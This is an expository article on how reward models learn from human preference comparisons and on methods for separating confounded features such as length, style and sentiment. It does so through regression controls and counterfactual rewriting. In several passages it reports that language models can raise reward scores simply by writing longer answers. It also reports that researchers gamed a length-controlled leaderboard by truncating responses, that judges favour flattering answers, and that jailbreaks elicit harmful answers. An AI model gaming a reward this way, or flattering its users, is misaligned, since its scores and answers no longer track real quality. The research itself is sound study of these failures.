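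For text, positivity is unattainable in practice. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 different sequences of 100 words, too many for any dataset to cover even if only a tiny fraction make sense. Most pairs that do appear have only one judge. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore replace positivity with two assumptions about features. Latent sufficiency means that some list of features of the prompt and the response determines the score. Latent positivity means that every combination of these features, for the prompt and both responses, has some chance of appearing. According to their second proposition, we can then predict the choice between two new responses from the average choice in pairs with the same features.

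The two assumptions are hard to satisfy together. Sufficiency is more plausible for a long list of features, but each yes/no feature multiplies the number of combinations in a pair by four. Ten such features allow about a million combinations for each type of prompt. In the logic of preference, holding more features equal could make a claim vacuous, and here it can leave no data to average. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (Zhang and Cai, 2025) describes a similar problem in medicine, where researchers use doctors' notes to adjust for differences between patients. In the paper's simulation, treated and untreated patients overlapped well on the one factor that mattered, but the overlap seemed to disappear as the researchers added more text features to the patients' descriptions.

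Some combinations are also rare. A complete answer usually needs some length, so few are succinct, and language models tend to answer questions about work formally, so few of those answers are casual. Leaving a feature off the list doesn't solve this, because if it affects people's choices and tends to accompany a listed feature, the listed feature's estimated effect will include the effect of both.

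The prompt's features have to be on the list too, because they can change which response is better. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of conciseness, which readers want more of in a summary than in a story. The type of task changes how concise the best response is, so its effect doesn't cancel out when the two scores are compared, as it would if it added the same amount to both.

These assumptions are sufficient but not necessary. Someone who assumes that weights add up, as in the example of correctness and length, needs far fewer combinations, but the model will be wrong wherever features interact.

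### When judges write their own prompts

Unconfoundedness concerns who judges which responses. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, some users are medical experts who ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and like them. Other users seldom ask about such topics. A reward model trained on all these choices may learn that people who ask about niche topics want jargon, but a patient who has just received a rare diagnosis does not.

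On Arena and in PRISM, users write their own prompts, so the type of prompt can depend on who is judging. If developers assigned prompts at random, experts and patients would judge the same answers, though they would still disagree. Alternatively, developers could record who the judges are and estimate each group's preferences. This requires every group to see every relevant combination of features, and patients may hardly ever see the answers that experts see.

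### Two experiments with known preferences

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how much correlated features matter by constructing preference data from a known reward. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset with scores from 0 to 5 for each response's truthfulness and instruction following. They defined the true reward as one quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score. In each comparison, they labelled the response with the higher reward as preferred and broke ties at random.

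They then drew four training sets of 15,000 pairs, each with a different correlation between the advantage in truthfulness and the advantage in following instructions. The reward models received only the texts and the winner of each pair. One test used new pairs with the same correlation as in training. The other used only conflict pairs, in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

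The share of conflict pairs in this table comes from their formula, 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation. The formula assumes that differences are normally distributed.

| Correlation in training | Conflict pairs in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on conflict pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
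| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Guessing would be right half the time. Conflict pairs are harder even without correlation, so correlation explains only the fall from 64.5% to 57.8%. But a developer who tested the models only on pairs like those in training would have seen accuracy drop by less than 2 points and might not have noticed a problem. Across all of UltraFeedback, the correlation between the two scores is 0.63.

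A response that is better on some features and worse on none wins under any positive weights. So if judges follow a fixed rule without error, only conflict pairs, where each response is better on some feature, can provide information about the weights. When judges make errors, as real ones do, other pairs also help a little, because a response with a larger advantage wins more often.

The second experiment concerned confounding. It used HH-RLHF, in which annotators judged helpfulness on one set of prompts and harmlessness on another. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, had created artificial labels that apply each criterion to the other set. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar mixed the original and artificial labels in different proportions and trained three kinds of reward model, all of which were given the criterion behind each choice.

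The basic model received the criterion as an extra input. The "multihead" model extracted one set of features from the text and scored them separately for each criterion. The "adversarial" model was a multihead model also trained to discard any information that would reveal the criterion. The table shows how often each model predicted the choice correctly when the criterion did not match the prompt, as when someone judges the helpfulness of replies to a harmful request.

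| Training choices in which criterion and prompt match | Basic | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

When the criterion always matched the prompt in training, every model did little better than chance on mismatched cases, though the adversarial model was right on 68.4% of matched cases. The more elaborate designs did slightly worse than the basic one on mismatched cases, but they helped once a tenth of the training choices were mismatched.

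Both experiments used small networks on top of a fixed language model, Llama-3-8B, so larger reward models may well be more accurate. Their scores for combinations of features missing from their data would still be guesses.

### What varies within real pairs

A dataset can't reveal a preference about a feature that never differs between the two responses in a pair. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates measurable preferences, which are features that vary within pairs, from expressed preferences, which are features that also predict the judges' choices.

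One study derived its features from the data instead of starting with a list. For each pair, the researchers converted both responses to lists of numbers that represent their meaning and subtracted one list from the other. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to represent each difference with about four out of 32 features, and a language model to put the features into words, such as "uses emojis". Finally, they used logistic regression to estimate how well each feature predicts the preferred response when both responses have the same number of words.

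They applied this to seven datasets. The features that vary depend heavily on how the responses were produced. Participants in the PRISM and Community Alignment datasets had the same instruction, to talk with a model about their values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models, which differ mostly in style, tone and whether they answer at all. Community Alignment's came from asking one model for four answers that reflect diverse values, so they differ more in content, such as whether they discuss social justice. In both datasets, judges could not express a preference about a feature that all the answers shared.

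The same feature can also raise a response's chance of being preferred in one dataset and lower it in another. Flippant jokes help a response on Reddit and Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. On Arena, a response's predicted chance of winning is 31 percentage points lower when it refuses the user's request than when its opponent does, whereas HH-RLHF's annotators prefer replies that deflect unethical requests. Developers often combine such datasets to train one reward model.

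An expressed preference need not be a ceteris paribus preference. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasise sustainability do 34 points worse. Yet three quarters of the annotators describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, and Movva and colleagues found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the questions. The annotators probably objected to off-topic answers, not to sustainability itself. A reward model that learned to penalise sustainability in general would mark down a good answer to a question about recycling.

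Movva and colleagues removed questions with an objectively correct answer, such as those about mathematics and code, so their results don't show how judges weigh correctness against style. They also caution that a feature that predicts choices may not cause them.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what people say they want with what they reward. The 1,396 PRISM participants in their analysis had rated the importance of seven qualities, including factuality, creativity and safety, and then rated 29,347 responses. The researchers computed measures of the seven qualities from the text of the responses. Length, formatting and the language of refusal, which the survey never mentioned, were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as these measures were.

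One explanation is that people don't know what influences them. Another is that the computed measures are poor, because a program can count words more easily than it can recognise factuality. The second explanation has some support, because participants who cared more about a quality did favour models that other people perceived as strong on it. People also seem to know what they want when the feature is concrete. Participants who asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more.

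Researchers in 2023 and 2024 concentrated on length. They found that reward models of the time favoured long responses, and that language models could raise their scores just by writing more. Movva and colleagues therefore hold length constant, and their results show that length was only one of many features that can appear to explain a preference caused by another feature.

### Why judges disagree

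OpenAI reported in 2022 that the annotators for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Very different situations could produce that figure. Each annotator might have an 84% chance of choosing the better response in every pair, since 0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73, or they might all agree on 46% of pairs and choose at random on the rest. Bradley–Terry fitting doesn't determine which is the case, and *Judging with Confidence* (2025) points out that it treats all disagreement as noise around one true preference.

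In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some recorded choices express no preference. Survey researchers have long found that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and give a different answer when asked again months later. In other cases, people form a preference on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people often have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, but they expect more of these problems with questions about values, such as whether an answer is harmful or politically neutral.

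Researchers looked for annotators with inconsistent ratings in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset about harm. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing any group of annotators would reverse some narrow majorities, but the researchers also report that the inconsistency is biased in one direction. If so, collecting more ratings would not average it out.

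Judges who are each consistent may still use different criteria. When asked which response is more helpful, one may look for information, another for emotional support and a third for practical steps. Each would choose the same response if asked again, so a test of consistency would not reveal the difference. Clearer instructions would bring the judges into agreement if they only interpret "helpful" differently, but not if they want different things. In that case, developers have to decide whose preferences to follow.

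Some differences in preference are matters of taste. In the Community Alignment dataset, most annotators strongly prefer bulleted lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% prefer paragraphs. Learning individual tastes is hard because each person provides few judgements. Chen and colleagues found stable differences in how much people care about features such as length, but with a median of six conversations per participant, information about the individual improved predictions by at most 0.13 percentage points.

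A reward model trained on pooled opposite preferences can also learn something that no judge intended. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that, in early experiments, models trained on conflicting pairs tended to rely on irrelevant cues such as plain-text formatting. Researchers can study such conflicts only if they have each annotator's choices. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues for publishing individual annotations, and notes that the HelpSteer2 dataset at first contained only the average of five annotators' scores.

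### One score for many judges

Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out what a reward model's single score means when judges differ. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the judge's identity, criterion or mood. They prove that fitting a Bradley–Terry model to such choices ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a response beats the others. The proof assumes that every pair is equally likely to appear and that the model can give each response any score.

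At the best fit, slightly changing one response's score cannot reduce the loss. If we ignore the small penalty added to guarantee a solution, this is true exactly when the response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the scores must rank the responses in the same order as their actual averages.

Suppose three judges rank responses A, B, C in that order, and two rank them B, C, A.

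| Response | Chosen over A | Chosen over B | Chosen over C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model scores B highest, although a majority prefers A to B and a majority prefers A to C. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that an option can beat every other head to head and still lose a Borda count. A would have scored highest without C in the data, so the ranking of A and B depends on a third response. The three judges who like A best could also make it win by pretending to prefer C to B. That would cut B's average to 40% and raise C's to 50%, both below A's.

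Borda counts also don't reflect how much judges care. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American scheme for poorer students. If 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit when an answer mentions the grant and the other 20% gain 10, mentioning it gives an average benefit of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. But four out of five users choose the answer without it, so the reward model learns to score that answer higher.

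A better way of fitting the scores couldn't fix this, because everyone would make the same choices even if the poorer students gained only 1 point and the average were −0.6. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove in general that choices alone don't determine average benefit when there is hidden context. The two rankings do agree if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, but it doesn't here, because the Pell Grant matters far more to some students than to others.

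A reward model can be trained to predict a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single score. One version predicts an average and a spread, and another gives a probability to each of several possible scores. The first version still ranks all responses by their averages, so it can't represent circular preferences, where A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. The second version can, because each response can be likely to outscore the next, as happens with some sets of three dice.

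They tested both on HH-RLHF. With the model that predicts an average and a spread, the text explained 89% of the variation in scores after training on the helpfulness choices, 77% after training on the harmlessness choices, and only 53% after training on the two sets together. The lower figure showed that the combined data mixed two criteria, although nobody had labelled them.

They also tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on both halves of the data preferred the harmful answer for 25.1% of these prompts. The second version, which gives each response a range of possible scores, did so for only 13.4% when responses were compared by the bottom of their ranges. It was slightly worse at recognising helpful responses, with 66.2% accuracy compared with the ordinary model's 68.2%. A wide range is a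 sign that judges or criteria conflict over a response, but it doesn't show which feature they disagree about.

### The case for comparing whole responses

Despite these problems, comparing whole responses has the advantage of testing what people actually read. It also lets a judge account for interactions between features without having to describe them. She can welcome a remark about sustainability in an answer about recycling but dislike it in one about tax, or accept a long explanation in a beginner's guide but not in a summary. Researchers who tested one feature at a time would need to know in advance which features interact to get the same information.

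They would also need a complete list of features, which Kobalczyk and van der Schaar consider implausible. Even with features extracted from the data, Movva and colleagues achieved, on average, only 67% of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing. The rest may come from features that are hard to put into words, combinations that a simple regression misses, or cues that nobody would want to reward.

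All three sets of weights for correctness and length predict equally well which of two typical responses people will choose, as long as correct responses are still the longer ones. But the difference matters because developers use the scores to train a language model, which learns to do whatever raises them. With weights of (2, 0) it can raise its score by being correct, and with weights of (0, 2) by writing more, even if what it writes is wrong.

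## Holding features fixed by regression and by rewriting, 2024 to 2026

If the correct answers in a dataset are always the longer ones, more data of the same kind cannot show whether judges reward correctness or length. Researchers have tried to separate such features in two ways. Some use regression to estimate, from whatever variation in length a dataset contains, what judges would have chosen at equal length. Others have a language model rewrite a response to change one feature and leave the rest alone. The original and the rewrite form an approximate matched pair, called a counterfactual pair.

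### Taking length out of a leaderboard

AlpacaEval is an automatic test that ranks chatbots. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, answers 805 instructions and compares its own answers with those of the chatbot under test. The chatbot's win rate is the average probability that GPT-4 Turbo prefers its answer. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* what the win rate would be if the chatbot's answers were as long as GPT-4 Turbo's.

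For each chatbot, they fit the formula

P(chatbot wins) = σ(θ + φ × tanh(d/s) + ψ × γ),

where σ is the logistic function of the Bradley–Terry model. Here d is how much longer the chatbot's answer is than GPT-4 Turbo's, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and γ measures how difficult the instruction is. The regression estimates the chatbot's general advantage θ, the effect of length φ, and the effect of difficulty ψ. The function tanh levels off at −1 and 1, so an enormous difference in length counts for little more than a large one. To get the length-controlled win rate, they set d to 0 in the fitted formula and average over the instructions.

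They tested the method by telling chatbots either to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible.

| Chatbot | Measure | Told to be concise | No instruction | Told to give detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Length-controlled | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | Win rate | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1 | Length-controlled | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

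GPT-4 Turbo could beat its own ordinary answers just by giving more detail, but controlling for length almost eliminates this advantage. Claude's length-controlled win rate still rises from 18.2% with concise answers to 30.3% with detailed ones, perhaps because the detailed answers include useful material that the concise ones leave out.

The ranking changed too. An older version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as GPT-4 Turbo's, rose 20 places. A version of the open model Mistral, whose answers were 28% longer than GPT-4 Turbo's, fell eight places.

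Dubois and colleagues compared both rankings with the one from Chatbot Arena (now Arena), which is based on people's votes. Across 38 chatbots, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 after controlling for length, although with a p-value of 0.07 the improvement could be chance. If it is real, it suggests that GPT-4 Turbo favours long answers more than Arena's users do. Those users may also care about length, and the Arena ranking would reflect that.

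Arena's developers soon applied the same idea to people's votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reports that the ranking changed after they controlled for length and markdown, the simple code that produces headings, bold type and lists. In general, a regression can do this by adding a term for each style feature to the Bradley–Terry formula. If θ is a chatbot's strength and d₁, d₂ and so on are the differences in style between two answers, then

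P(A beats B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + …).

Ranking chatbots by θ then compares them as if their answers had the same style. In 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added two controlled features: the number of emojis and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. The developers planned to offer this control in every category of the leaderboard.

### When the controlled feature is part of quality

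Regression can also remove differences that judges are right to care about. Suppose all of GPT-4 Turbo's answers are 200 words long and include a brief explanation. A chatbot answers 90% of the instructions in 300 words, with a full explanation, and the rest in 100 words, with none. The judge looks only at the explanations. The chatbot wins 88% of the time when it gives a full explanation and 12% when it gives none, so its overall win rate is 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.12, or about 80%.

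In a regression that includes length but not explanation, being 100 words longer adds 2 on the logistic scale and being 100 words shorter subtracts 2. The regression predicts a win rate of 50% at equal length. Controlling for length has removed the chatbot's whole advantage, although the judge ignored length.

The 50% figure is right if the chatbot could reach 200 words only by shortening its explanations. If it could fit a full explanation into 200 words, it would still win 88% of the time. "The same answer, but shorter" can mean either of these, and regression cannot separate the two because the data contain no full explanations in 200 words, which is another instance of the positivity problem.

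Dubois and colleagues found an extreme case while looking for ways to game the length-controlled win rate. They cut GPT-4's responses to a few characters, except for those that were much better than GPT-4 Turbo's and about as long. The resulting set had a win rate of 3.7%, which length control raised to 25.9%. The shortened responses lost because they no longer contained an answer, but the regression attributed the losses to length and so predicted that the responses would do well at full length. A penalty on large values of φ lowered the controlled win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncontrolled rate.

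The same difficulty arises with sentiment. Chen, Chiang and Li (2025), who carried out Arena's extension, note that their analysis is observational and that positive sentiment may be correlated with answer quality. If cheerful answers are also better, removing the effect of cheerfulness removes some of the effect of quality.

### Rewriting a response twice

Rewriting can supply combinations that the data lack, such as a full explanation in fewer words. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) use rewriting to measure how sensitive a reward model's score is to a feature. They first consider the obvious method, subtracting the average score of responses without the feature from the average score of responses with it. If negative film reviews also contain more typos, this method mixes the effect of sentiment with the effect of typos, however many reviews there are.

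Asking a language model to change the sentiment "and change *nothing* else" doesn't fully solve the problem, because the rewriter often corrects the typos as well. Reber and colleagues therefore rewrite each response twice:

1. Take a response that has the feature, and have GPT-4o remove the feature.
2. Have GPT-4o put the feature back into the rewritten response.
3. Score both rewrites with the reward model, and subtract the score of the version without the feature from the score of the version with it.
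4. Treat responses that lack the feature in the opposite order, and average all the differences.

The comparison excludes the original response and uses only the two versions that have been through the rewriter. One example uses a feature that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel, with typos added to the reviews that do.

| Version | First words | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Score |
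|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "It wsa great" | yes | yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | "Great to see" | no | no | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | "It was great" | yes | no | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. Comparing the two rewrites gives the right answer, 0.

Two assumptions are enough to make the errors cancel on average. One is that the rewriter's accidental changes are equally likely in both directions, so that it corrects typos as often when adding the feature as when removing it. The other is that the reward model's score is a sum,

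score = f(feature, whatever rewriting never changes) + g(whatever rewriting may change by accident).

The expected difference between the two rewrites is then

f(with feature) + average of g − f(without feature) − average of g,

and the averages of g cancel. The condition is a form of the additivity that economists needed for separate scores. If typos cost more in a positive review than in a negative one, the errors no longer cancel. Reber and colleagues present their theorem as proof that the method can work under some conditions, not that it always does.

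In the experiment with vowels, as Reber and colleagues added more typos, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero while the other two estimates became increasingly negative. They also tested the methods on a program that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, which should not respond to length. They selected reviews so that length and positive sentiment were more and more strongly correlated, until every positive review was long and every negative one short. The simple difference in averages then showed a large effect of length. Both rewriting methods estimated an effect near zero, but only the double-rewrite estimate was unaffected by the selection.

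On actual reward models, the double rewrite gave much smaller effects than the simple difference for length, complexity and helpfulness, and larger ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues conclude that the "length bias" other researchers reported may be mainly an artefact of simple comparisons. Developers had designed one of the tested models to correct several biases of another, including length bias. By Reber and colleagues' estimate, it had improved less than it seemed to, and its developers may have accidentally made it penalise complexity.

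The method measures the reward model, not the people whose choices were used to train it. Reber and colleagues also caution that they do not know how a given sensitivity in the reward model would affect a language model trained on its scores.

### Comparing reward models with people

To learn whether a reward model weighs a feature as people do, researchers have to show both the same counterfactual pairs. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this for five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o answer 100 questions, then used the double-rewrite method to make one version of each answer with more of the feature and one with less. Three people judged each pair, and their majority vote counted as the human preference.

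They tested four reward models, built on Gemma-2-27B, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-2B, all trained on the same public collection of preferences, Skywork. They also used Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges.

The reward models' rankings differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases on average, where chance would give about 50%. For jargon and vagueness, they differed more than half the time. The reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. They scored the version with more jargon higher in 47.5%, while people preferred it in 20.9%. They scored the more structured version higher in 89.5% of pairs, but people preferred it about as often, and disagreement on structure was only about 15%. The three language models used as judges chose the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it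 about half the time.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the amount of each feature with the choices made by people and by a strong reward model. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was slightly negative for people (−0.12) and clearly positive for the reward model (+0.36).

The human majority is a weak standard for some features. The published rates of agreement imply that all three judges made the same choice in only 14 of the 89 length pairs that had a clear majority. Judges picking between the two options at random would all agree a quarter of the time, or in about 22 pairs, though these judges could also declare a tie. Agreement was much higher on vagueness, with 56 unanimous verdicts in 98 pairs, but those questions required specialist knowledge, so the judges were the researchers, who knew what the study was about. Some of the 39.4% must therefore come from unstable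 human verdicts rather than faults in the reward models.

The training data offer a partial explanation of the difference. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, annotators had chosen the structured response 65.5% of the time when only one was structured, and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained it. Yet people chose the version with more jargon in only 20.9% of the rewritten pairs. In ordinary responses, technical terms may accompany expert knowledge, and a reward model can learn to reward the terms. In the rewritten pairs, the terms mostly make the response harder to understand. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that a feature is easier to notice when it is the main difference between two responses. If so, isolating a feature changes how much weight people give it, as does changing which options they see together.

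### Retraining on rewritten responses

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models with new training pairs. For each feature, they found pairs in the Skywork data in which neither response had the feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, and trained the reward model to prefer the chosen response to this altered one. They used 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, and added some ordinary conversations when training against structure and jargon. Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

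| Feature | Change in disagreement (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly distinguishable from chance. For structure and sycophancy, the estimated change was for the worse. Before retraining, the reward models favored structure about as much as people did and flattery less than people did, but the added feature counted as a fault in every new pair.

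The two responses in each new pair also differ in more than jargon. GPT-4o added jargon to the response that was already worse, so a reward model can often predict the right choice without learning anything about jargon. A better-controlled pair would consist of the rejected response and its altered version, but somebody would then have to decide whether the jargon had made it worse.

### Deciding in advance what should matter

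Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind and other institutions, make that decision explicitly in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. They divide the features of an answer into causal ones, such as factual accuracy and relevance, which determine its quality, and spurious ones, such as length and formatting, which only accompany it. Their method, Crome, adds two kinds of pair to the ordinary training data.

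To make the causal pairs, a language model lists the features that matter for a question, then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one feature while changing as little else as possible. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.

For the neutral pairs, they attach two existing answers to an unrelated question and label the result a tie. An accurate answer and an inaccurate one about the Berlin Wall are equally useless to someone who wants a bread recipe, so the reward model should learn to ignore whatever else distinguishes them. If Δ is the difference between their scores, a tied pair adds

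−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

to the training loss. This is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. Nobody has to list the spurious features, because two arbitrary answers will differ in many of them.

These additions can resolve the earlier ambiguity between correctness and length, in which any two weights that added up to 2 fitted the choices. A causal pair might compare a correct, long answer with a wrong one of the same length, which rewards correctness alone. A tied pair, with one long answer and one short one, pushes the weight on length towards zero. But the result would be the same even if the judges had cared only about length, because the labels on the new pairs come from the researchers' assumptions, not anyone's choices.

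Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench for Bradley–Terry reward models built on Gemma-2-9B.

| Part of RewardBench | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.3% | 97.2% | 96.3% |
| Difficult chat | 58.9% | 69.2% | 65.8% |
| Safety | 69.3% | 73.1% | 84.1% |
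| Reasoning | 91.2% | 94.4% | 95.7% |
| Average | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |

Crome's lead over RRM comes mostly from safety, and RRM does better on difficult chat. With a second type of reward model, which reads both answers together, Crome averaged 87.8% and RRM 82.5%.

reWordBench tests more directly whether a reward model ignores irrelevant features. It alters the model's inputs without changing their meaning, for example by paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant code. With the same Gemma model, the second type of Crome reward model did better than the alternatives on 21 of 23 such alterations. It was still quite sensitive to them, since its accuracy was 19.8% lower than on RewardBench, compared with 21.5% lower for RRM.

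The improvement does not seem to depend on using a very strong language model to write the pairs. When Gemma-3-27B, a smaller open model, wrote them, Crome still scored 85.2% on RewardBench, compared with 82.5% for RRM.

The researchers also tried other kinds of tied pair. In one, the rewriter matched the rejected answer's causal content to the chosen answer's but kept the rejected answer's style. In another, it paraphrased an answer. Every kind of tied pair improved on causal pairs alone. Unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench, and answers with matched content worked best on reWordBench. Srivastava and colleagues distrust paraphrases because changing an answer's style can accidentally change its content. Using an unrelated question avoids that risk because it requires no rewriting.

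A reward model could fit the tied pairs by learning that all off-topic answers are equally bad, while still rewarding length in on-topic answers. The training loss does not rule this out. The results on reWordBench suggest that some of what the model learns from the tied pairs carries over to relevant answers, but the method depends on the network generalising in this way.

### Giving less weight to unstable pairs

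*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the judges' choices as the only labels and uses rewritten responses only to decide how much each choice counts. The rewrites are versions of each chosen response with plainer formatting, less padding or a more neutral tone. Most of the changes follow fixed rules rather than using a language model, and automatic checks reject versions that differ too much from the original. For example, the numbers in answers about mathematics and code must stay the same.

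During training, they compute two quantities for each pair. Let m be the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score, and m′ the same margin after the chosen response has lost its surface features. The margin change is |m − m′|. The preference flip is 1 if m′ is negative, meaning that the reward model now prefers the rejected response, and 0 otherwise. If there are several altered versions, they average each quantity over them. The sensitivity of the pair is

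s = margin change + μ × preference flip,

where μ sets the penalty for a flip. The pair's weight in the training loss is 1 − s, but never less than 0.1.

Suppose μ is 0.5. If plain formatting reduces the margin from 1.2 to 0.9, s is 0.3 and the pair's weight is 0.7. If it reduces the margin from 0.5 to −0.2, the margin changes by 0.7 and the preference flips, so s is 1.2 and the weight falls to 0.1. The formula does not adjust for the size of the original margin. A fall from 6 to 5 also reduces the weight to 0.1, although the predicted chance that the chosen response wins only drops from 99.8% to 99.3%.

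Liu and colleagues used the HelpSteer3 dataset to train reward models built on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The table shows the models' accuracy on RM-Bench, whose hard part contains pairs in which surface features are a poor guide to quality.

| Reward model | Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Bradley–Terry | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | DynaCF | 91.1% | 78.2% | 50.0% | 73.1% |
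| Qwen3-8B | Bradley–Terry | 90.3% | 76.6% | 49.8% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | DynaCF | 90.4% | 78.0% | 54.4% | 74.2% |

The gains are largest where surface features mislead, but on hard pairs DynaCF only raised the smaller model from below chance to no better than chance. On RewardBench2, a newer version of RewardBench, the smaller model's overall score rose from 63.5% to 66.1%, but the larger model's rose only from 67.9% to 68.0%.

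Liu and colleagues found that the smaller model's score on RM-Bench depended on when they computed the sensitivities. Computing them once, before training, gave 66.4%, which is worse than ordinary training. Computing them once after a short warm-up gave 67.7%. Updating them at intervals during training gave 70.6% to 72.6%, with more frequent updates scoring higher, and the full method reached 73.1%. Their explanation is that a reward model has no shortcuts to detect until it has started to learn them.

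Reweighting cannot add information that the choices lack. If the correct answer is always the longer one and a reward model gives correctness and length a weight of 1 each, shortening the chosen answer reduces every margin from 2 to 1, so every pair's loss is multiplied by 0.1. This does not change which scores fit the choices best, so it is still unclear whether correctness or length was preferred. DynaCF can help only if the dataset also contains pairs that the reward model can get right without relying on surface features.

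### Can length change while content stays the same?

All these rewriting methods assume that a feature can change on its own. This is nearly true of typos, but length is harder to change alone because added words also add content. In one example, Bharadwaj and colleagues lengthen a sentence about how regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version adds mentions of jogging and cycling, "at least 30 minutes daily", and the hormone cortisol. It is wordier, but it also contains advice that the short one lacks, and someone may prefer it for that advice.

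Their vagueness pairs deliberately differ in content. The instructions call for a vague version that covers a wider range of topics in little detail and a precise version that covers the most relevant topic in more depth. People who choose the precise version are therefore also choosing depth over breadth.

Rewriting twice does not necessarily help with changes of this kind. Reber and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4o lengthened a list of the advantages of solid-state drives and then shortened it. The reward model scored the original 0.134, the long version 0.174 and the shortened version 0.163. The estimated effect of length is 0.040 from the first rewrite alone and 0.010 from comparing the two rewrites. But the shortened version kept some of the explanation that GPT-4o had added while lengthening the list. The smaller estimate leaves out the value of that explanation, which is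 correct only if "length" means wordiness rather than saying more. Reber and colleagues' finding that length has little effect on reward models' scores depends on the same choice of meaning.

Errors that occur in only one direction do not cancel. When GPT-4o made a description of a criminal justice degree more negative, it changed what the degree "is able to" provide into what it is "unable to" provide. The reward model's score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when GPT-4o made the text positive again. The reward model may have been reacting to the tone, but the negative version was also false. Both rewrites changed accuracy along with sentiment, so subtracting one score from the other does not separate their effects.

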